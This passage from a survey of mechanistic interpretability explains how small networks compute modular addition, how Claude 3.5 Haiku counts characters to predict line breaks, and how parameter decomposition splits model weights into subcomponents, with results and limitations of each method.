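Each term is 1 for the right answer. One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score nearly as high. At the frequency $14 \times 2\pi/113$, for example, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998. At $35 \times 2\pi/113$ the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the terms widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

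The evidence about what enters and leaves the MLP is strong. The weights from the neurons to the logits have only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, $\cos(k(a+b))$ or $\sin(k(a+b))$ explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss, the penalty for giving the right answer too little probability. Removing them made the network worse than guessing.

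It was less clear how the MLP turns one set of features into the other. The identity contains products such as $\cos ka\cos kb$, but a neuron can only add its inputs and apply ReLU. Attention can multiply, because one input can affect how much weight a head gives to the other, and two of the heads seemed to do something like this. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed quadratic formulas in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. However, the team had fitted the formulas to the neurons' outputs, so the formulas don't explain how ReLU produces those outputs.

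Despite this gap, the account was useful for studying grokking, a delayed jump in performance on new data. The network answered its training pairs correctly early on but succeeded on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The team tested the network with only the five frequencies, and then with everything except them, and found that the circular algorithm had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400.

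### Two algorithms with the same circles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks trained on this task can use different algorithms. They call the one that Nanda's team described the clock. They found another, the pizza, in networks whose attention they had fixed so that every input got the same weight. Such a network can't use attention to multiply. It can only combine the two vectors by adding or averaging them, and their average is

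$$\tfrac12(\cos ka+\cos kb,\ \sin ka+\sin kb) = \cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This is the midpoint between two points on the circle. It lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite. The MLP doubles the angle, which also removes the ambiguity, since doubling two opposite angles gives the same direction. The resulting logits are

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

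If $a$ and $b$ lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the first factor is close to zero, so the network can hardly distinguish the answers. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it got 32.8% of pairs right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

The clock's logits don't have this factor, so the logits can distinguish the two algorithms. After the team isolated one circle of a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75%. The team also compared how a logit responds to a small change in each of the two input vectors. The two responses had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the pizza network, where only the sum of the vectors matters, and 0.33 in the clock network.

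Both networks place the numbers on circles, so the same description of their embeddings is correct for both, even though the networks compute different things from those embeddings. Many other networks perform neither computation. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left these for later study.

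Zhong and colleagues show that an MLP can double an angle by noting that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$ and that two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Trained networks use more neurons than this. In one network without attention, 44 neurons served a single circle. They wrote out the weights of all 44, calculated the neurons' total output at every angle and found that it was close to $8\cos(2t+2)$. This confirms what the neurons compute together but doesn't explain why 44 irregular sets of weights add up to a cosine.

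### Each neuron as one rectangle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the reason in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained a pizza network with $p = 59$ and 512 neurons, and described each neuron's input weights as a wave $\cos(ka+\phi)$ in $a$ and its output weights as a wave $\cos(kc+\psi)$ in $c$. For most neurons, a single frequency accounted for over 96% of the variance in the input. The output phase $\psi$ was almost exactly twice the input phase $\phi$ ($R^2$ above 0.99), and the phases were spread around the whole circle.

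Apart from the factor that depends on $a-b$ and the size of its weights, each neuron therefore adds

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)$$

to the logit for $c$. If there were a neuron at every phase, the sum over neurons would be an integral, and it would equal exactly what the network needs:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

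To derive this, let $\theta = k(a+b)/2+\phi$ and $\delta = k(a+b-c)$. Then $kc+2\phi = 2\theta-\delta$, and

$$\cos(2\theta-\delta) = \cos\delta\cos2\theta + \sin\delta\sin2\theta.$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)$ has the same value at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, the sine part integrates to zero. That leaves $\cos\delta$ times the integral of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos2\theta$. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the cosine wave, and the clipped wave is a sum of pure waves:

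$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac1\pi + \frac12\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta - \frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta + \dots$$

Over a full circle, the product of two cosine waves with different frequencies integrates to zero, so only the $\cos2\theta$ term contributes. The integral of $\cos^2 2\theta$ is $\pi$, which gives $\pi \times 2/(3\pi) = 2/3$. If the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the circle, $\theta$ shifts by $\pi$ and the result is the same.

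The doubling therefore comes from ReLU, so the MLP doesn't have to multiply its two inputs. Clipping a wave creates a component at twice its frequency, along with others that the network doesn't need. Because each output phase is $2\phi$, the double-frequency components of all the neurons reinforce one another and the others cancel.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each acts as one rectangle under the curve. The expression above gives the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives its width. Suppose there are sixteen neurons at equally spaced phases, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0.

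| Phase $\phi$ | Activation | Output weight $\cos2\phi$ | Height of each rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ±22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| ±45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| ±67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 |
| 90° or more either way | 0 | varies | 0 |

The heights add up to 1.765. Multiplying by the width, $2\pi/16$, gives 0.693, which is 4% above the exact value of 0.667. With 100 equally spaced neurons, the error would be at most about 0.1%. The formula $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is the same kind of sum with four neurons, spaced a quarter turn apart.

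### Why a short proof can measure understanding

Yip and colleagues tested this account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Gross's team trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all of the roughly 17 million inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, and requires no understanding of how it works. A proof can skip some inputs only if a fact about the weights guarantees how the network behaves on them. In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to.

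| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

When a proof simplifies part of the network, it has to assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out. A wrong account of the network therefore tends to give a loose bound or none, so a short proof is evidence of understanding only if its bound is tight. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention weights followed the simple pattern more closely. An algorithm that produces the same outputs through different steps usually wouldn't help, because the proof has to work from the network's actual weights.

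Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a way to evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation. The main obstacle is that small errors build up. They may mostly cancel in practice, but unless someone can show why, the proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that this could make a bound useless even in a one-layer network.

For the pizza MLP, a brute-force check has to cover all 3,481 pairs. Yip and colleagues instead go through the neurons once. The slope of the curve under the integral is never more than 2, so at a distance $x$ from a neuron's phase, the curve can differ from the height of its rectangle by at most $2x$. They add up these differences, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly $2\phi$. The result bounds the error for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, and calculating it takes time linear in the number of parameters.

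| Frequency (multiple of $2\pi/59$) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Always predicting zero would give a relative error of 1, so the bounds show that the account is at least partly right. But the bounds are more than ten times the actual errors. The proof leaves out the partial cancellation between errors from different rectangles, which Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate efficiently. By their own standard, they don't fully understand how the network arranges its rectangles.

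### What the integral leaves out

The bound covers only the $|x|/2$ term in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, at each neuron's main frequency, so it is not a guarantee about the network's answers. The clock formula fits the network's full logits better than the pizza formula does, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.86. For the $|x|/2$ term alone, the pizza formula has an $R^2$ of 0.99.

Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weak component in each neuron at twice its main frequency. This component reaches the logits through the $x/2$ half and adds a multiple of $-\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c))$. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, $\cos(k(a-b))$ is close to −1, so this term supports the right answer where the main term is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles at this doubled frequency but thought they mattered little after training.

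The account doesn't fit every pizza network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. Of the 100, 78 showed close phase doubling ($R^2$ above 0.9) at every key frequency, and only 54 met the team's test for evenly spread phases. The actual integration errors were all below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies in these 100 networks. The account doesn't cover clock networks or those with non-circular embeddings.

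The phases may not need to be very evenly spaced. In the team's main network, the gaps between neighbouring phases at one frequency averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as uneven as random placement would make them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a similar network, if each neuron has independent random phases for $a$ and $b$ and its output phase is their sum, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as neurons are added.

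Other follow-ups extend the account to new tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained on modular multiplication also use only a few frequencies, once the numbers are written as powers of a single number and ordered by exponent. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$ modulo 7, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. With the numbers in their usual order, the networks appeared to use all frequencies at once, which had made the algorithm seem less interpretable.

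### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited width, which is common in source code, emails and court rulings. The model learned to do this from ordinary text. It needs to know how many characters the current line already has, how wide the document's lines are and how long the next word is, and it has to work these out from a list of tokens. In the paper's main example, the lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

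An attribution graph for this prompt showed the main stages. Latents for the position in the current line and latents for the width of the previous line together activated latents for the distance to the edge. The distance latents then combined with latents for the planned word to promote a line break. The graph identifies the quantities at each stage, but it doesn't show how the model counts or compares two counts.

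Ten latents responded to the character count, each over its own range. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The team also averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten decoder directions lie along this curve, and the two or three latents active at a time locate points between them. A linear probe could still read the count from a single direction with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the averages do not lie on a straight line.

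A simplified example shows why a curve is useful. An attention head could compare a count $n$ with a width $L$ by taking the dot product of their representations. If both are stored as distances along a line, the result is proportional to $nL$, which doesn't peak when the two are close. If they are stored as points on a unit circle, at angles $\alpha n$ and $\alpha L$, the dot product is $\cos(\alpha(n-L))$, which is highest when they are equal. If the head also rotates the count forward by $5\alpha$, the dot product is highest when five characters remain.

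One circle doesn't separate nearby counts precisely enough. If each character turns the angle by 2°, two counts that differ by 5 still have a similarity of 0.985. Adding a second circle that turns four times as fast lowers the similarity, averaged over the two circles, to 0.875. But the similarity then no longer falls steadily as the counts get further apart. It is −0.14 for counts that differ by 22 and 0.5 for counts that differ by 45. The model's curve has such ripples, and Gurnee and colleagues show that they result from fitting many distinguishable points into a few dimensions. Sums of circles fit the model's curve well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions. Researchers have found similar curves for colours, dates and years.

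### How the heads count and compare

The comparison in Claude resembles the rotating circle. When the model reads a line break, it uses another curve to store the width of the line that just ended. Certain heads, called boundary heads, transform the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. According to the 2026 edition of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 in the residual stream. After a boundary head's transformation, the similarity peaks close to 1, at widths slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width.

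One boundary head can't distinguish all the relevant distances, because its output is much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Three heads in the same layer use different shifts, and their outputs add up to a curve that does distinguish them.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so one linear rule can check whether the word is too long to fit. The team derived such a rule from average activations and tested it on real text. The rule scores a place where a line should break higher than one where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

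The model produces the count mainly with attention heads in its first two layers. At the start of a line, a head attends to the previous line break, and after a few tokens it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends to the line break it contributes an estimate of about 16 characters, adjusted for long or short tokens. After the switch it contributes a higher estimate. Other heads switch at different points. In the first layer, each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, and only their sum is curved. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

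### Testing the account and finding its limits

Gurnee and colleagues tested several of these steps on the model. Removing the subspace that holds the count hurt predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for other counts, and changing only six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line. They got similar results by changing the model's representation of the number of characters left, which takes only two dimensions.

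The team also used the account to find inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention generally disrupted it more. This is good evidence that the heads matter in the way described, because the team used the account to predict a failure on text unlike the examples used to find the heads.

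The team doesn't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, though it might use the longest or an average that favours recent ones. They didn't study uncertainty about the count, documents whose line width changes, or cases with several plausible next words of different lengths. They set the MLPs aside when explaining the count because attention affected it about four times as much. The final decision must involve more than the linear rule, since some words consist of several tokens. They relied on latents alone to explain the choice of the next word.

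Two attempts to repeat the study on open models give some reason for caution about how general its findings are. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on models including Llama 3.1 8B and reports a disagreement with Anthropic's findings.

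### What the lists of features lacked

For modular addition, researchers knew in 2023 about the sines and cosines on each side of the MLP. To explain the pizza MLP, Yip and colleagues had to add a phase for each neuron, a rule linking its input and output weights, and an integral that gives the total. For line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues had to add a position along each curve, how far each head shifts one curve relative to the other, and an account of how the heads' outputs combine.

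Both explanations go beyond naming features. In each case, many separate components turned out to be points along one continuous variable, and their weights followed a simple rule in terms of that variable. One could instead list how strongly each boundary head connects each count latent to each width latent. With ten latents of each kind, the list would have 100 numbers per head. It could be accurate, but Gurnee and colleagues say that stopping there incurs a "complexity tax", because the description is needlessly complicated.

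The latents were still essential. The team first tried using only probes and patching, but made little progress because they didn't know to separate the character count from the line width. The latents' top-activating passages didn't help much either, because dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the team tested them on text wrapped to known widths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* similarly found that automatic labels often miss what SAE latents do in counting.

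The two explanations differ in how much they let someone calculate. The integral gives the main part of a pizza network's logits for any pair of numbers, with a known error. The line-breaking account predicts when a boundary head will attend to the previous line break and which changes to the character count will move the break, but it gives no formula for the probability of a line break. It also depended on knowing in advance what to measure. Characters in a line are easy to count, so activations could be averaged for each count. Gurnee and colleagues expect the approach to be much harder for concepts that don't vary along an obvious scale, and deception is probably one of them.

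## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

The researchers who explained how networks do modular addition and line breaking analyzed the networks by hand and knew in advance which quantities to look for. Parameter decomposition is meant to find a network's mechanisms automatically by splitting up its weights. Goodfire, the company where several of the method's developers work, calls the parts it hopes to find the "atoms" of neural network computation.

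The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of parameter subcomponents:

$$W \approx U_1V_1^\top + U_2V_2^\top + U_3V_3^\top + \dots$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the matrix's input with the direction $V_c$, multiplies the direction $U_c$ by the result, and adds that to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because a network may fit more mechanisms into a matrix than the matrix has dimensions.

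The "Golden Gate" neuron described earlier computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. Its input weights form one subcomponent, which reads $a+b$ and writes to the neuron. If the text contains only "Golden", the neuron outputs 0 with or without this subcomponent, so removing it has no effect on that input. If the text contains both words, removing the subcomponent changes the output from 1 to 0. The other, two-neuron "Golden Gate" layer has different weights and therefore different subcomponents.

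### What makes a good decomposition

A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split that meets four requirements, each with its own term or constraint in training.

| Requirement | How training encourages it |
|---|---|
| The subcomponents add up to the original weights | A penalty on whatever is left over |
| The model needs few of them on any input | A penalty on their total importance |
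| The others can go in any combination | A penalty if removing them changes the output |
| Each one is simple | One read and one write direction each, and an extra penalty on frequent use |

To apply the middle two, the team trains a second network to give each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. Training then scales each subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g$ is 0, it can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's output should hardly change.

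The second network's listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights for the model studied below, roughly eight times as many as the model itself has. Anyone can test whether the network has identified the subcomponents that matter by removing subcomponents and looking at the model's output. But the network does not explain why a subcomponent matters on one text and not on another.

This is the third version of the method. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on each input, then trained the top few to reproduce the output. Each component was as large as the whole model, so the method would have needed an enormous amount of memory for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with the small subcomponents described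 above and the gradients with a trained importance network, and chose $r$ at random. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones where the first version struggled.

Random choices of $r$ were too weak a test for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition could pass the test under random removals even when an optimiser could find specific removals that made the output worse than random guessing. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore searches for damaging values of $r$ throughout training.

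### Why any combination must be removable

Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together and checking that the output stays the same is too lenient a test of a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample in which each training text has its own subcomponent, which produces the model's output on that text and counts as important only there. One more subcomponent makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition passes the test perfectly, but it is a lookup table and doesn't explain how the model works.

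Suppose a layer has a single weight, 2, and the data contain only the inputs 1 and 3. The lookup table has one component for each input, both with weight 2, and a leftover of −2. The correct output for the input 1 is 2.

| Components left on | Total weight | Output for the input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 2 | 2 |
| Its own and the one for 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Its own and the leftover | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

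The lenient test checks only the first row. The strict test also checks the second and third rows, where the lookup table fails. A single component of weight 2, important on both inputs, passes both tests.

The strict test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's output on one text and another set accounts for its output on a second, the two sets together should account for both outputs. In the lookup table, combining the two explanations gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both inputs.

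The strict test can make unused subcomponents look important, however. Suppose 1,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some value. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.3 in magnitude, which the model may be able to ignore. But a search that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count all 1,000 as important for this reason, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit noise in any one text. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition should have.

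The penalty on frequent use deals with a different problem. Some early subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input pointed along the read direction or against it. Splitting such a subcomponent doesn't reduce total importance. If it is important at eight tokens, four for each job, the total is 8 before the split and 4 + 4 after it. The extra penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of tokens. This expression is about 25.4 for one subcomponent at eight tokens and 18.6 in total for two at four each, so training now favours the split.

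### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large collection of text and code. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding or unembedding. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use at the end of its training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

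The next table shows the model's loss when different subcomponents are left on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
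| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 3.02 to 4.9%. The difference is small, but late in training even small improvements take a lot of compute. The subcomponents marked as important therefore reproduce most of the model's behaviour but miss some of what it learned last.

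The results are worse when the removals are chosen to do damage, even though they involve only subcomponents that are supposed to be unimportant. The team measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, at which point the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, but the team expected to do substantially better, and doubts whether the decomposition is robust enough yet for explanations of single texts to be combined into an explanation of the model.

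Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their subcomponents with transcoders that replaced all four MLPs. With the usual training for each method, the subcomponents gave a lower loss at the same sparsity under all three ways of counting active parts. But this comparison favoured the subcomponents, which are trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, the advantage disappeared. The table below gives the increase in loss over the original model, with the best result where transcoders were trained and run under the same conditions.

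| Method | Each layer gets the original model's activations | Each layer gets activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders performed better than the subcomponents in the conditions they were trained for and far worse in the other condition. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which a faithful copy of an MLP would not do. This is better evidence for parameter decomposition than the original comparison, because faithfulness matters more here than a slightly lower loss.

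The method did not split the weights more finely when more subcomponents were available. As the number available varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Retraining with a new random seed gave less reassuring results. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's read direction and its closest match in another run was 0.52, and for write directions it was 0.48. Untrained decompositions scored 0.13, and ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the same network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. If so, a claim about one subcomponent needs the same caution as a claim about one SAE latent.

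### Attention across several heads

Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns could not show why a head attended where it did. Subcomponents give a partial answer. Leaving out an adjustment for the distance between tokens, the attention score between the vectors $x$ and $x'$ at two positions is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} (V_i^\top x)\,(U_i^\top U_j)\,(V_j^\top x')$$

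The first factor is how strongly the query subcomponent responds at one position, the middle factor comes from the weights alone, and the last is how strongly the key subcomponent responds at the other position. The model's second layer uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so each head has 720 pairs.

One pair of query and key subcomponents makes tokens attend to those just before them. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, whereas removing other query subcomponents had little effect. The pair does this in several heads at once, so studying the heads separately would have split one mechanism into several. In another, more specialised pair, the query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs and the key subcomponent responds to "it", so together they detect phrases such as "it is".

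The model uses the recent-token pair almost everywhere. One commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. Requiring each input to need few subcomponents helps separate circuits only when different inputs need different subcomponents.

### Closing a bracket

Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. To find out how, the team recalculated the importance values for this prompt alone, requiring only that the model still make the same prediction. The strict test left 158 subcomponents, while the lenient one, which switches everything else off, left only 14. These 14 predict ">" correctly by themselves but fail completely when a search can turn some of the others back on.

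The small graph still highlights the main route. Two subcomponents in the output matrices of the third and fourth MLPs contribute most to ">". The team removed them from the original model:

| Removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The one in the fourth layer | 0.158 |
| The one in the third layer | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

With both removed, the model tends to predict other closing symbols such as ")". It still seems to detect that something is open, but no longer that it is an angled bracket.

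Attention carries information about the bracket to the position of "v". In the second layer, that position attends to "<" partly through the recent-token pair and partly through a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation and formatting. The resulting information helps activate a more specific query for opening delimiters in the third layer, so the two layers work at least partly in sequence. Removing what the third layer's attention writes at "v" cuts the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279.

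Removing what the second layer's attention writes there cuts the probability of ">" to 0.015. The lenient test would not have shown this effect, because removing the same subcomponents with everything outside the larger graph switched off leaves the probability at almost 1. The subcomponents that would have favoured other tokens are also off, so less support is enough to keep ">" likely.

The same pattern appeared in a second example, predicting "her" after "The princess lost", where the strict test kept 150 subcomponents and the lenient one kept 6. The six alone raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895, above the original model's, but a search could push it below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the problem affects a lot of earlier work, because researchers often look for circuits by switching everything else off.

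The team could suggest a role for most, but not all, of the subcomponents in the bracket graph, and they don't claim to understand the whole graph. Its edges measure influence on this one prompt, not the functions being computed.

### Rewriting a subcomponent

If a subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, changing its write direction should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the third layer that matters on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", aiming to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces.

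The edit worked, but it also changed some other predictions. The team compared it with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained matrix to an existing one. After training on ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so this was a favourable case for the manual edit. But they also used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, which someone without the decomposition would have had to find another way.

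Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran a cleaner test on a 12-layer model. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers decomposed only what the model needs for these two lines and kept the rest of each weight matrix as a single remainder. They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. Because the training had not rewarded subcomponents for behaving sensibly after a swap, this is good evidence that they match real connections in the model. However, the researchers tried only these two pairs, and short memorised phrases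 are probably among the easiest things to edit.

### Larger models

Decomposing the weights on selected inputs also takes less compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition to recover 1,638 subcomponents that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. A model made of only these subcomponents behaved similarly to the original on CSS and poorly on everything else. They warn that if a model has several redundant mechanisms for one task, the method might recover one and leave the others in the part of the weights it doesn't decompose.

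The first outside test of parameter decomposition does not support the claim, made by Bushnaq and colleagues in May 2026, that the method is "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the adversarial method to one matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four passages that activated one subcomponent and a fifth that activated a different one, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen 3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing subcomponents chosen for their effect on a particular SAE latent was no more selective than removing random ones.

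Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored between 57% and 68% on the first task. They also decomposed single matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model. Several of the adversarial method's settings need careful tuning for each new model, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure. Even so, nobody has yet shown that the adversarial method gives interpretable subcomponents in a model with billions of parameters.

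The rival method trains an SAE-like dictionary together with the subcomponents, and each latent switches one subcomponent on or off. It also trains on the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Their subcomponents are easier to label and edit, but the training doesn't directly rule out a lookup table.

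### Interactions and simplicity

Subcomponents have one clear advantage over transcoder latents as parts of an explanation. They run inside the model's own architecture, with its own nonlinearities, so there is no replacement layer that might compute something else. Anyone with the 158 subcomponents for the bracket can calculate what they do, but nobody has yet described that calculation in a form much shorter than the weights.

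The main difficulty is in the MLPs. In the four-layer model, each subcomponent of an MLP's output matrix reads from 3,072 neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly to everything the input subcomponents write to it. Even for the "Golden Gate" neuron, we can't tell that it computes AND just from knowing that a subcomponent reads $a+b$. We also have to know that the neuron subtracts 1 and cuts off negative values. With thousands of neurons and many active subcomponents, the combined function could be very complicated.

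Most input subcomponents in an MLP may interact very little. If a model looks up where the Eiffel Tower is and adds months in the same MLP, interactions between the two circuits would cause errors, so training should discourage such interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how much pairs of input subcomponents interact by checking whether they write strongly to the same neurons and matter at the same tokens. On a scale where a subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The second layer had more interactions than the other layers, perhaps because its decomposition is partly wrong. The estimate is crude because it doesn't measure whether an interaction affects the output.

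Researchers also lack an agreed measure of simplicity. Parameter decomposition favours short descriptions of the weights in use, but a short list of weights can still perform a complicated calculation. Bushnaq and colleagues call their penalties proxies and have no reason to think they are the best ones. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the explanation with the shortest description among those that are faithful enough. Because that length depends on the language used and on what the reader already knows, they substitute a measure based on the model's structure. Researchers might therefore disagree about which of two decompositions better explains the bracket circuit, even if both pass the strict test.

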